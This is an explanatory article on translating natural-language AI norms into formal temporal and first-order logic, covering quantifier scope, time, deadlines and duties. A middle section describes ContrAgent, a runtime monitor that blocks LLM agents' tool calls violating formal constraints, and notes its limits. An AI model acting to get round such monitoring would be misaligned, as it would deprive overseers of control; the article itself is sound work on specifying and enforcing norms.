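# Translating natural-language AI norms with quantifiers and time into formal constraints

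## What has to be settled before a norm in English becomes a formal constraint?

Companies and regulators write most of their rules for AI systems in ordinary language. These rules, called norms, state what an AI system or its operator must, may or must not do. An engineer who wants to check automatically whether a system keeps a norm can ask a language model to judge, but the judgement may change on a second try. The engineer can instead translate the norm into a formal constraint, which is a formula in a logic whose symbols have fixed meanings. A program can then test the system's behaviour against the formula and return the same verdict every time. Because an English sentence often has several possible meanings, or readings, and a formula has only one, somebody has to choose a reading before the norm can be translated.

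*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies this kind of ambiguity as a central obstacle to aligning AI systems with rules in natural language. The paper draws a comparison with American law, where legislatures and agencies can redraft an unclear rule and judges have established principles for interpreting one. AI developers' methods in 2025 had no equivalent of either.

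Even a norm as short as "everyone will be treated fairly" leaves open who is covered and what fairness means. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* begins its six principles for AI with a similar norm, "AI systems should treat all people fairly." The question directly beneath it is about how a system could allocate things such as information and opportunities fairly, but only to "the humans who use it", which is a different population. Someone whose loan application a bank's AI system rejects belongs to "all people" but may never have used the system. Microsoft's *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI* adds that systems should avoid "affecting similarly situated groups of people in different ways", which makes fairness a comparison between groups, whereas the shorter principle could concern each person separately. Such ambiguity is acceptable in a statement of values, and Microsoft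 presumably never meant it as a specification, but an engineer who wants a formula has to choose which people it covers and whether it compares groups or concerns individuals.

### Predicates, quantifiers and time

A predicate is a property or relation that may or may not hold of given individuals. Agent(x) is true when x is an agent, and CanPrevent(x, y) is true when x can prevent y. Quantifiers express quantity. The symbol ∀ means "for every", so ∀x (User(x) → Adult(x)) is true when every user is an adult. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", so ∃x (User(x) ∧ Adult(x)) is true when at least one user is an adult. The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A quantifier's domain is the set of individuals that x can stand for, and the scope of a quantifier or ¬ is the part of the formula it applies to. Much of the difficulty in translation arises because English lacks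 the brackets that mark scope in a formula.

Norms also concern time. A trace is a record of what holds at each successive moment of a system's behaviour. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977, describes single traces with four operators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) explains that Pnueli had in mind programs such as operating systems, which run without finishing, so a specification has to describe the whole run.

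| Operator | Meaning | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | at every moment from now on | The train never passes a red signal | G ¬pass_red |
| F | at some moment from now on | The message will arrive | F arrived |
| X | at the next moment | The agent's next step is to ask for confirmation | X ask |
| U | until | The applicant keeps trying until she succeeds | try U succeed |

The operators can be combined, so G (sent → F arrived) means that whenever someone sends a message, it arrives sooner or later. In computer science, "from now on" includes the present moment, so F arrived is already true at the moment of arrival, while many philosophers use a version that starts just after the present. U requires its second condition to become true eventually, which "until" in English often does not, so try U succeed is false of a trace on which the applicant tries forever and never succeeds.

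Plain LTL has no quantifiers. Its smallest parts are whole propositions such as "arrived", with no individuals inside them, so a norm about "everyone" needs first-order temporal logic, which adds ∀ and ∃ to the temporal operators. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula in that logic is valid. Engineers who have a short, fixed list of individuals usually avoid this problem by writing the condition out once per individual and joining the copies with ∧. This works for three robots, but not when new users keep arriving.

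### The order of quantifiers

Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, train language models to turn English requirements for groups of interacting agents into logic. One of their examples is "Every agent can prevent a breach", which has two readings:

- **Possibly different breaches:** ∀x (Agent(x) → ∃y (Breach(y) ∧ CanPrevent(x, y))). For every agent there is some breach that this agent can prevent.
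- **One common breach:** ∃y (Breach(y) ∧ ∀x (Agent(x) → CanPrevent(x, y))). There is a single breach that every agent can prevent.

Suppose a system has two agents and faces two possible breaches. Only agent 1 can revoke passwords, and only agent 2 can patch servers.

| | Break-in with a stolen password | Break-in through an unpatched server |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | can prevent | cannot prevent |
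| Agent 2 | cannot prevent | can prevent |

The different-breaches formula is true here because each row contains a "can". The common-breach formula is false because neither column has "can" in every row. Whenever the common-breach formula is true, the different-breaches formula is true as well, because if all the agents can prevent the same breach, each of them can prevent something. The common-breach reading is therefore the stronger norm, and the difference matters in practice. If agent 1 crashes, the system in the table has no defence against stolen passwords. A system that satisfies the common-breach formula keeps its defence against at least one breach whichever agent survives.

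Duchier, Gardent and Niehren (2005) point out in *Scope Underspecification* that the two formulas for a sentence of the same form, "Every yogi has a guru", have the same components and differ only in the order of the quantifiers. A translator who gets each word right can therefore still produce the wrong constraint.

A third meaning, which neither formula captures, is that every agent can prevent every breach, ∀x ∀y ((Agent(x) ∧ Breach(y)) → CanPrevent(x, y)). A security team would probably want this, and some readers will take "a breach" to mean "any breach". This formula is also false in the situation the table describes.

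### "Every" with "not", and groups

Negation has scope, just as quantifiers do. In LibreTexts' *Scope ambiguities*, the linguist Paul Kroeger discusses the proverb "All that glitters is not gold". If ∀ has scope over the negation, the proverb means ∀x (Glitters(x) → ¬Gold(x)), or nothing that glitters is gold. If the negation has scope over ∀, it means ¬∀x (Glitters(x) → Gold(x)), or at least one thing that glitters is not gold. The proverb has the "not all" meaning, but Kroeger also collects real sentences with the "none" meaning, such as the apparent software complaint "All social features are not working."

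The norm "All agents will not see customer data" can mean either that not all agents will see the data or that none will. If a company gives 40 of its 100 agents access, it complies under the first reading but has 40 violations under the second.

Groups bring in another pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) uses the sentence "The politicians lifted the piano". On the distributive reading each politician lifted it, so there were as many liftings as politicians. On the collective reading they lifted it together, and perhaps none of them could have done so alone. Aruta and colleagues have a version for robots: "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." Their formulas use one more symbol, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, which means that the agents in A have a strategy that secures what follows whatever anyone else does. With the names shortened, the two readings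 are:

- **Distributive:** ⟨⟨Rover1⟩⟩ G ¬in_hazard_1 ∧ ⟨⟨Rover2⟩⟩ G ¬in_hazard_2 ∧ ⟨⟨Rover3⟩⟩ G ¬in_hazard_3
- **Collective:** ⟨⟨Rover1, Rover2, Rover3⟩⟩ G ¬in_hazard

If rover 3 has a broken camera and stays safe only because rover 1 sends it directions, the collective formula can be true while the distributive one is false.

The example also represents the phrase "a hazardous area" only through the single proposition in_hazard. In an appendix, Aruta and colleagues analyse the same sentence again and find a quantifier ambiguity like the one about breaches: either each rover has some area, possibly its own, that it can stay out of, or there is one area that all the rovers can stay out of. The pair of formulas that their dataset stores as the correct answer expresses neither meaning. It fits the ordinary understanding, that rovers stay out of hazardous areas altogether, provided that in_hazard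 means "in any hazardous area". Whoever defines that proposition therefore settles a question of scope, perhaps without noticing.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

All the sentences so far are ambiguous in the strict sense. Each has several distinct, definite meanings, and the remedy is to choose one. Two other defects look similar, but choosing a reading doesn't fix them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats borderline cases as the hallmark of vagueness. "Bald" is vague, whereas "bat" is ambiguous. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and Vagueness* locates ambiguity in the mapping between levels of representation, such as from a sentence to its logical structure, and vagueness in the meanings of particular terms. "Fairly" is vague because it has borderline cases. If a bank approves 70% of applicants from one district and 69% from a comparable one, few people would call that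 unfair. Many would if the rates were 70% and 30%, and nobody can confidently classify some of the cases in between. Even if an engineer puts ∀, G and Fair(x) in the order the norm's author intended, the formula is still as vague as Fair. Setting a threshold, such as a maximum permitted gap in approval rates, helps, though a slightly different threshold would have served as well.

A clear sentence can also leave out information. A man who says he is visiting one of his three sisters hasn't specified which one. Similarly, "Everyone will be treated fairly" leaves out who does the treating and in which dealings. Microsoft's principle specifies who (AI systems) but not which dealings. The engineer has to ask the author for the missing information, because grammar doesn't supply a finite list of completions to choose from.

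These defects can be hard to tell apart. For a linguist, whether "everyone" means users or all people is mostly a question of context, because the word keeps its meaning and the situation supplies the set of people. For an engineer, the classification matters less than the need for someone to specify that set as the domain.

Ambiguity is probably the easiest of the three to miss. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warn that customers and developers can disagree about what a software requirement means without knowing it, sometimes with disastrous results. A programmer tends to notice a gap when there is nothing to type in, and people usually ask about a vague word. When a sentence is ambiguous, each side has a complete and definite meaning in mind, so nobody thinks to ask.

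### From the sentence to the constraint

Translating a norm takes five steps: finding its possible readings, choosing one, defining its predicates, encoding it, and checking the result. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that does much of this for AI agents, meaning language models that act by calling software tools. One of its example policies requires approval before a refund and limits refunds to $42.

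Even this policy has several readings. One approval might cover all later refunds, or each refund might need its own, which is the order of quantifiers again. The $42 might limit each refund or all of them added together, which is distributive against collective. The formula that Xiao and colleagues use requires an approval to occur, forbids refunds before it, and compares the amount of each proposed refund with 42. In the notation above it comes to

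(¬refund U approval) ∧ G (refund → amount ≤ 42).

So one approval is enough, and an agent that has it could pay out $42 ten times without breaking the constraint. A shop might want exactly that, or might find it unacceptable. Only the policy's author can say which, and getting that answer from the author is a separate task.

Defining a predicate means tying it to something a program can observe. ContrAgent uses a fixed set of tests, such as whether the agent calls a given tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, and whether a count stays under a bound. Some norms cannot be expressed this way. When Xiao and colleagues wrote constraints for a set of customer-service tests, they kept the 37 policy rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out the rules that depend on facts in the company's database.

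In ContrAgent, a language model drafts the formula with placeholders, and an ordinary program then binds the placeholders to predicates from the vocabulary. Other software compiles the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the trace one event at a time. Encoding a norm can also add requirements that the English didn't have. U requires its right-hand side to eventually become true, so the refund formula is false for a session in which the customer never wants a refund and nobody approves one, even though few people would take "no refunds before approval" to forbid such a session.

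ContrAgent translates each formula back into English for a person to review. This will expose a wrong limit or a missing condition, but it is less effective at catching ambiguity. If the formula comes back as "refunds require approval", a reviewer who meant one approval per refund will see nothing wrong, even if the formula means something else.

### What a system does with the result

In planning, a program searches for a course of action whose trace satisfies the formula. In verification, a program called a model checker tests whether the formula holds in a mathematical model of the system before anyone switches on the real one. Aruta and colleagues connected their translator to a model checker named VITAMIN, so a requirement typed in English goes more or less directly to verification. The checker rejects ill-formed formulas, but it cannot detect when a well-formed formula has the wrong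 meaning, so it will correctly verify a property other than the one intended.

Monitoring compares the formula with what the system does. ContrAgent can replay a recorded trace afterwards, or it can stand between the agent and its tools and block a call that would permanently violate the constraint. If the agent proposes a $50 refund under the $42 limit, the monitor stops the call before any money is paid. In tests on customer-service procedures with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the monitor raised the share of forbidden tasks that the system correctly blocked from 32% to 98%. The agent completed 90% of the permitted tasks with the monitor and 91% without it. A machine can therefore enforce a formula quite well once it exists, but it will enforce a wrong reading of the norm as reliably as a right one.

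The logic itself limits what live monitoring can detect. The constraint G (refund → F confirmation) requires a confirmation at some point after every refund. A monitor cannot establish a violation while the session is still running, because the confirmation may still come. Xiao and colleagues handle this by reminding the agent of its outstanding duties at the end of the session and recording a failure if it still does not act. If a norm's author wants the confirmation within five minutes, the norm has to state that deadline.

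## What does a norm leave open about time?

A norm can leave several things about time unsettled, including the deadline. "The operator will test the system for bias" doesn't specify when the first test is due or whether one test is enough. The words alone don't establish that the operator has a duty, since a company could use the same sentence as a forecast in a press release.

### Prediction, promise or command

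People use "will" to predict, to promise and to give orders. A false prediction means the speaker made a mistake, while an unfulfilled promise or order means somebody has broken a norm. The formula `F test` is the same in all three cases, so a checker can report that a trace makes it false, but not whether anyone is at fault.

Some organisations settle this by convention. NASA's systems engineering handbook reserves "shall" for requirements, "will" for facts or declarations of purpose, and "should" for goals, so under its convention "everyone will be treated fairly" isn't a requirement. Most companies that publish principles don't follow NASA's conventions, so an engineer who finds "will" in a company's principles has to ask what the company meant. "Shall" is a more reliable sign of a requirement, but not a perfect one. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European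 AI Act*, note that it mainly introduces obligations in the Act, although legal texts also use it to establish something, as when a statute provides that a board shall have nine members.

According to *Will done Better* (Cariani and Santorio, 2018), philosophers have mostly treated "will" as a tense, which moves the time of the sentence forward, while linguists have collected a lot of evidence that it is a modal, like "must" and "would". Kissine (2008), in *Why will is not a modal*, sides with the philosophers, but his examples show why the question is hard. "Oil will float on water" is a general truth, and "Mary will be at the opera now" is a guess about the present. So a translator can't assume that "will" refers to the future.

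### When the future starts

A norm that applies "from now on" can leave open when "now" is. Suppose a company writes a norm in January, adopts it in March and deploys the system in June. In LTL, a formula is true of a trace if it is true at the trace's first moment (Governatori 2014, *Thou Shalt is not You Will*), so "now" is when the trace starts. If an engineer starts the trace at deployment, the constraint G ¬biased_decision doesn't cover a pilot in April, even if the people who adopted the norm in March meant it to.

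LTL counts the present moment as part of the future, but the tense logic of the philosopher Arthur Prior doesn't. Hinrichs (1988), in *Tense, Quantifiers, and Contexts*, defines Prior's past operator so that P p is true at time t if p is true at some time t′ < t. The strict "<" excludes t itself, as does the matching future operator. An engineer who wants Prior's version in LTL can write X F p, which is true if p is true at the next moment or later.

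If the operator tests the system on the first day of the log, F test is already true, but X F test is true only if another test follows. G ¬biased_decision prohibits biased decisions from launch day onward, while X G ¬biased_decision prohibits them only from the next step. Whether a norm includes the first step hardly matters when a step is a millisecond, but it matters more when each step is a software release.

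### Once, always or on every occasion

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes an explanation of why "I will write the report" means that I will do it at some point. "I write the report" is true of a stretch of time if I write the report somewhere within it, and the rest of the sentence supplies a stretch of future time. By the same reasoning, one test makes "The operator will test the system" true. But "The operator will keep the logs encrypted" describes a state, and most people would expect it to last. Kissine's sentence about oil differs from both because it concerns every occasion when somebody puts oil on water.

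Whoever wrote the testing norm could have meant any of these patterns. Suppose an operator tests the system only once, at launch, and then updates it every month for as long as it runs.

| Reading | Formula | Does this operator comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Once | F test | Yes |
| Always | G test | No, a test would have to be in progress at every moment |
| Again and again | G F test | No, another test would have to follow every moment |
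| After each update | G (update → F test) | No |

Even the stricter formulas allow very little testing. An operator who tests once a century, forever, satisfies G F test. An operator who never updates the system satisfies G (update → F test) without testing anything. An operator who makes twelve updates, runs one test, and never updates again also satisfies that formula, because the test comes after all twelve updates. If the author wanted a test between each update and the next, the formula has to require it.

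The position of a negation matters in LTL, even where it seems to make no difference in English. *The Modal Future*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Cariani's book of that name, gives the pair "The gardener won't do it" and "It is not the case that the gardener will do it", which sound equivalent. In LTL, ¬F share means that the agent never shares the data, whereas F ¬share means that there is some moment at which it isn't sharing the data. An agent that shares customer records all day except for one second satisfies the second formula. A translator who replaces "will" with F and "not" with ¬, in the order of the English words, will produce F ¬share.

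Sometimes neither position is right. Hinrichs discusses "Vincent did not leave", where Vincent is a ship. The speaker means that the ship didn't leave on a particular occasion, not that it has never left any port, or merely that at some past moment it wasn't leaving. To handle such cases, Hinrichs uses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the time of speaking, the time of the event, and the "reference time" from which the speaker views the event. Norms rely on reference times too. In a paragraph about open complaints, "The agent will not contact the customer" probably means G (complaint_open → ¬contact), but on its own it looks like a permanent ban.

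### The time of a noun

Unlike a verb, a noun has no tense, but it still has to be true of somebody at some time. The linguist Mürvet Enç developed this point in *Towards a referential analysis of temporal expressions* (1986), and her best-known example is "Every fugitive is now in jail." As Shimada explains in *A Scope Theory of Non-presuppositional Noun Phrases*, the sentence would be a contradiction if the noun and the verb shared one time, because nobody is on the run and in jail at once. It means that everyone who *was* a fugitive is now in jail. With Prior's P, this is ∀x (P Fugitive(x) → InJail(x)).

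In norms, the same gap often appears with job titles. "The safety officer will approve every release" has two readings:

- **De re ("about the thing"):** ∃x (SafetyOfficer(x) ∧ G (release → Approves(x))). The person who is safety officer now approves every release.
- **De dicto ("about what is said"):** G (release → ∃x (SafetyOfficer(x) ∧ Approves(x))). Whoever is safety officer at the time of a release approves it.

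If Ana holds the post now and Ben takes over in May, Ben's approval of a June release satisfies the de dicto formula. The de re formula still requires Ana's approval, even if she has left the company. The results differ because ∃ is outside the scope of G in the de re formula and inside it in the de dicto formula.

Enç argued that scope can't account for every case. Musan's *On the Temporal Interpretation of Noun Phrases* (1995) discusses Enç's examples, including "Every member of our investment club will buy a house." This sentence can cover both current members and people who will join later. If the future tense is an operator, "member" applies at the future moment when the operator is outside the quantifier and at the present moment when it is inside, but never at both. Enç concluded that nouns take their times from context, independently of tense.

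Musan also reports the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's reply that if "every" ranges over all individuals who exist at any time, an implicit restriction can pick out the right ones. Giving the noun its own operator can make that restriction explicit in a formula, as in ∀x (F Member(x) → F BuysHouse(x)). This covers current and future members because F in LTL includes the present.

Musan thinks Enç generalised too far. "Many fugitives are now in jail" can be about people whom the police have recaptured, but "There are now many fugitives in jail" can only be about people who are still fugitives. In Musan's account, the noun phrases that can have a time of their own are mainly those with strong determiners, such as "every", "all" and "the", rather than weak ones, such as "a", "some" and "three". O'Leary (2018) reviews this division in *Constraints on the Evaluation Times of Noun Phrases*. Berthold,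 in *Crew members of the Titanic*, has since proposed a different explanation, based on the class of the noun and the context.

Norms often use "every" and "all", which can leave open when someone must belong to the group. "All users will receive a copy of their data" may or may not include people who closed their accounts last year. "There will be a reviewer on duty" is clearer, because the person must be a reviewer while on duty. Linguists still disagree about what determines the timing, so an author who cares about former users should mention them.

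### Duties that start and stop

LTL describes what happens and has no symbol for what ought to happen. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, adds the operator O, so that O p means "it is obligatory that p". *Governing Governance* (2017) contrasts "you should not murder", which has no temporal element, with a duty to submit a paper before a deadline, and explains that logicians commonly handle the second kind by combining a deontic logic with a temporal one. Once a formula contains both kinds of operator, their order matters:

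- **O F publish:** the company has a duty now, which it can fulfil by publishing at any time from now on.
- **F O publish:** at some time from now on, the company will have a duty to publish.

"The company will have to publish a safety report" can mean either F O publish or O F publish, where F is "eventually" and O is "it is obligatory that". If a law takes effect in two years, F O publish can be true today of a company that has no duty yet. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, separates duties from facts by giving every step of a trace two labels, Force for the duties in force at that step and State for what is actually the case. F O publish means that the duty will appear in Force at some step. O F publish means that the duty is in Force now, and publication may appear in State later.

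Governatori uses those two labels to define several types of duty. His examples come from a 2012 Australian telecommunications code. One of its norms requires suppliers to demonstrate "fairness and courtesy, objectivity, and efficiency" in handling complaints, and the code lists actions they must take to do so.

| Type | When the company violates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual: in force at a single step | The required thing isn't the case at that step | Acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by phone |
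| Achievement: in force over an interval | The required thing isn't the case at any step in the interval | Acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days |
| Maintenance: in force over an interval | The required thing fails to be the case at one or more steps in the interval | Take no credit action over a disputed sum while the complaint is open |

Prohibitions are typically maintenance duties. Some achievement duties can be performed early, and Governatori calls these preemptive. For example, an Australian law against money laundering requires certain movements of cash to be reported at any time before they take place. A duty to acknowledge a complaint isn't preemptive, because nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it.

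A deadline also leaves open whether the duty continues after it passes. A supplier who misses the two working days has broken the code but still has to acknowledge the complaint. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) contrasts two cases. A customer's duty to pay an invoice within 30 days may continue after the deadline, but a baker's duty to deliver a wedding cake ends with the wedding, because the guests then have no use for the cake. "The operator will delete the data within 30 days" is presumably like the invoice case, but the wording leaves this open.

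They also report that other papers express a duty to do φ before δ as OBL(φ U δ), where OBL is their symbol for O. With LTL's definition of U, this would require φ to hold continuously up to the deadline. That suits another of their examples, a customer who must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account, but not the invoice, which the customer must pay only once. An achievement duty needs something like ¬deadline U pay, meaning the deadline doesn't arrive until the customer has paid.

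### Can LTL express norms without O?

Instead of using O, engineers often write a norm as a plain LTL formula and count every trace that makes it false as a violation. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori argues that LTL might not be suitable for this. An agent can break a norm and carry on, and can sometimes make up for the breach. He invents a privacy act with three rules:

1. A company may not collect personal information without a court order.
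2. If it does so anyway, destroying the information before looking at it is a defence.
3. It may not collect medical information unless it has permission to collect personal information.

Suppose a company with no court order collects both kinds of information and then destroys the personal information. The second rule excuses the first breach, but the company never had permission to collect personal information, so it has broken the third rule. This trace still satisfies Governatori's LTL formulas.

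Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the formulas are at fault and LTL isn't. Governatori had translated "A is permitted" as F A, which means that A will happen. Permission to do something is quite different from a forecast that somebody will do it. They sort all possible traces into those that comply fully, those that comply weakly because the company has made up for its breaches, and those that violate the act. The formula for a violation is

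F (¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy))).

The formula is true when, at some moment, the company has no order and either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys afterwards. It correctly picks out the trace above. The reply works for this act, but the formulas Alechina and colleagues wrote record Governatori's own list of which situations comply and which don't. A person first had to work out that list from the three rules.

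They add in a footnote that a real law would set a time limit for the destruction rather than require it "eventually". Under their formula, a company that has kept the personal information for thirty years may still be complying, because it could destroy the information next year.

### Why a duty without a deadline is never violated

The norm "The operator will notify users of a data breach" can be written as G (breach → F notified). If a breach occurs on day 1 and the operator has notified nobody by day 1,000, the record still doesn't contain a violation, because the operator could notify the users on day 1,001. However long the record is, it can be continued in a way that satisfies the formula.

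If the norm requires notification within three days, an operator that has not given notice by the end of the third day after the breach has violated it, and nothing later can change that. Signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for numerical signals, attaches time intervals to its temporal operators, so an engineer can write the duty as F[0,3] notified, with time in days. In LTL, the engineer can express the same deadline by making each step one day and writing notified ∨ X notified ∨ X X notified ∨ X X X notified.

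Computer scientists call the two kinds of property liveness and safety, terms that Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy the property. "The agent never deletes a backup" is a safety property because nothing the agent does after deleting a backup can undo the violation. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. "The agent will eventually delete every backup" is a liveness property. "Safety" in this sense has nothing to do with harm, although the second example could be far more dangerous than the first.

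Many norms combine safety and liveness. Xiao and colleagues' condition ¬refund U approval requires that no refund comes before approval, which is a safety property, and that approval eventually comes, which is a liveness property. LTL also has a weaker "until", written W, that drops the liveness requirement. Governatori defines φ W ψ as (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, so ¬refund W approval is also true of a session with no refunds and no approval. A monitor can detect every violation of the W formula as soon as it happens.

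Another way to get a verdict on a liveness property is to declare the record closed. In *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021), a trace is a finite run of a business process from beginning to end. The operator violates an achievement duty if something triggers the duty and the required state doesn't follow within that run. This works when the process has a natural end, such as the closing of a customer's case. For an AI system that runs for years, somebody has to choose the closing date, which becomes the deadline. The norm's author is probably better placed to choose it than the person who exports the log.

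Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues make the deadline's role explicit in their rules for the invoice. One rule creates a duty to pay that continues indefinitely, a second ends the duty when the customer pays, and a third derives a violation if the duty is still in force on day 31. Without the third rule, a customer who didn't pay would owe the money indefinitely but never be in violation.

### Time in the EU AI Act

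Lawniczak and Benzmüller wanted to know which kinds of logic a formal version of the AI Act would need. They read the relevant parts several times and recorded the types of expression they found, including obligations, exceptions, beliefs and references to time. One obvious reference to time is in Article 23, which requires importers to verify that a high-risk system conforms to the Act before they place it on the market. As Lawniczak and Benzmüller quote it, the article sets a latest time for the check but no earliest one. A less obvious reference is in Article 9, which sets duties for providers "when implementing" a risk management system. Lawniczak and Benzmüller take this to mean "while implementing" it.

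Their hardest case concerns notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether AI systems conform to the Act. Under Article 30, an authority may give this status only to bodies that have satisfied the requirements of Article 31. Under Article 36, if the authority has reason to think that a notified body "no longer meets" those requirements, it has to investigate without delay. Lawniczak and Benzmüller simplify the text and offer two analyses. In the first, a body has to meet the requirements only at some point before it receives the status. If it later falls short, it has violated nothing, and the investigation is an ordinary duty of the authority. In the second, the body has to go on meeting them, so falling short is a violation and the investigation is a response to it.

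The two analyses differ on whether the requirement applies once or always, and many companies have to follow this law. Lawniczak and Benzmüller present the choice mostly as a matter of finding a suitable logic, but it also affects whether the notified body has done anything wrong. In an earlier example they treat Article 31 as a source of obligations for notified bodies, which fits the second analysis better.

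Lawniczak and Benzmüller then encoded parts of the Act in a proof assistant, a program that checks logical derivations. The encodings handled obligations, prohibitions, permissions and duties that arise when someone breaks another duty, but they didn't cover the Act's references to time. The researchers did try one logic that includes time, to represent agents' duties, but their software couldn't find a model to confirm that their version was consistent. They give examples without counts, so their analysis shows that such gaps occur in the Act but not how common they are.

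### "As soon as possible" on a spacecraft

For *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that turns the craft or its solar panels towards the Sun and one that controls the thrusters. Two annotators from a team of five experts independently translated each requirement into LTL, and a senior engineer reviewed the final formulas. Ma and colleagues left out requirements with explicit numerical timing, such as a response within five seconds, because plain LTL doesn't express them. Any timing in the remaining requirements was therefore expressed in words rather than numbers.

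When Ma and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate the 112 requirements directly, it got 49 right, or 43.8%. It found 98.5% of the basic propositions, so its mistakes were mostly in combining them, often with the temporal operators. Their own system, Req2LTL, has the language model break a requirement into a tree of conditions and time expressions, then uses fixed rules to turn the tree into a formula. It got 88.4% right, leaving 13 errors, which they attribute to ambiguity or missing context in the requirements.

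One of the 13 says that the control system should "as soon as possible" start adjusting its heading after a verified command, "ultimately" reducing the deviation to less than two degrees. Req2LTL produced

G (command → (F adjusting ∧ F small_deviation)).

The second F is a fair translation of "ultimately", but the first allows the spacecraft to start turning next year. The experts' formula uses "X adjusting" instead, so the adjustment starts at the next step. Ma and colleagues say models tend to use a loose "eventually" like this when a requirement gives no clear time.

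GPT-4o also made the opposite mistake. In a requirement that the output "will be set" to one of four navigation modes, it left out F, so its formula required the output to be set at the moment the system entered the mode. The experts' formula allows time for the computation but sets no limit on it, so it has the same defect as the breach norm, that no finite record could show a violation.

The experts' formulas also reflect choices among readings. X is a reasonable translation of "as soon as possible" only if one step is about as long as the system needs, which the requirement doesn't specify. In another case, the software must use a weighted average of two sensor modules "unless" the system switches to a single module or regains its GPS signal. The experts translated this with U, so a spacecraft that ran correctly on both modules for its whole life would violate the formula. Presumably nobody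 intended this, and using W instead would avoid it.

The scores therefore measure agreement with one group of experts. The models tested are also no longer current, and newer ones may well combine the operators better. But even a better model can't recover a time limit that the engineers never wrote down. In the study, people supplied what was missing, using a diagram of each tree to correct all 13 errors within ten minutes. In the heading requirement, they only had to replace one F with an X.

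## How many readings does "everyone will be treated fairly" have?

"Everyone will be treated fairly" contains a quantifier and a reference to the future, so a translator has to decide what each covers and which has scope over the other. Suppose a bank adopts the sentence as a norm for the AI system that handles its loans. Let T(x) mean "x is treated fairly now". T(x) is true or false of one person on one day, which assumes somebody can judge fairness a day at a time. To turn T(x) into the norm, an engineer has to add ∀x for "everyone" and at least one temporal operator for "will".

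English often allows either order. É. Kiss and Pafel (2017), in *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, give the example "Some of us always showed up", which can mean that certain people came every time, or that someone came every time but not necessarily the same person. "Always, some of us showed up" has only the second meaning. The bank's sentence has no adverb at the front, so its word order doesn't determine which meaning is intended.

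### Two customers and three days

Suppose for now that the bank has only two customers, Ana and Ben, and that neither leaves. The bank treats Ana fairly on days 1 and 3, and Ben on day 2 only.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | fair | not fair | fair |
| Ben | not fair | fair | not fair |

If "will" means "at some point", there are two possible formulas:

- **Each on some day:** ∀x F T(x). For every customer, there is a day on which the bank treats that customer fairly.
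- **One common day:** F ∀x T(x). There is a day on which the bank treats every customer fairly.

∀x F T(x) is true here because each row contains a "fair". F ∀x T(x) is false because no column has "fair" in both rows. A system that shares out a small loan budget and each day favours one of the two customers at the other's expense can satisfy ∀x F T(x) without ever treating both fairly on the same day.

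If "will" means "always", the formulas are ∀x G T(x), which requires "fair" in every cell of every row, and G ∀x T(x), which requires "fair" in every cell of every column. Both are false for this record.

G F ("again and again") and F G ("from some day on") are also plausible patterns. F G would suit a bank that promises fairness once it has replaced a biased model. Each of the four patterns can go before or after ∀x, which makes eight formulas.

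### Which readings entail which

One formula entails another if every trace that makes the first true also makes the second true. With a fixed list of customers, ∀x G T(x) and G ∀x T(x) entail each other, because both require that every customer be treated fairly at every time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Temporal Logic* also derives the equivalence from axioms. Getting from G ∀x T(x) to ∀x G T(x) takes three steps:

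1. If the bank treats everyone fairly, it treats x fairly, whoever x is.
2. So if it always treats everyone fairly, it always treats x fairly.
3. Since x could be anyone, the same goes for every customer.

The other direction takes nine steps and uses the past operator P to look back to today from any later day. If ∀x G T(x) is true today, the bank treats each of today's customers fairly from today on, including on that later day. If the customers on the later day are the same people as today's, the bank treats every customer fairly that day. This holds for any later day, so G ∀x T(x) follows.

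F ∀x T(x) entails ∀x F T(x), because a day on which the bank treats everyone fairly is a fair day for each customer. The reverse fails in the record of Ana and Ben. If their pattern continues forever, with Ana's fair days odd and Ben's even, the two "again and again" formulas also differ in truth value. ∀x G F T(x) is true because each of them always has another fair day ahead, but G F ∀x T(x) is false because they are never both treated fairly on the same day.

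The two "from some day on" formulas are equivalent when the list of customers is finite and fixed. If each customer has a day from which the bank always treats them fairly, then the bank always treats all of them fairly from the latest of those days on.

So the eight formulas have six different meanings. On traces that never end, they are related as follows:

- G ∀x T(x) entails F G ∀x T(x), because "from some day on" can start on day 1.
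- F G ∀x T(x) entails G F ∀x T(x), because a good period that never ends always has another day to come.
- G F ∀x T(x) entails both F ∀x T(x) and ∀x G F T(x), because a common fair day that keeps recurring happens at least once, and every customer gets all of its recurrences.
- F ∀x T(x) and ∀x G F T(x) each entail ∀x F T(x).

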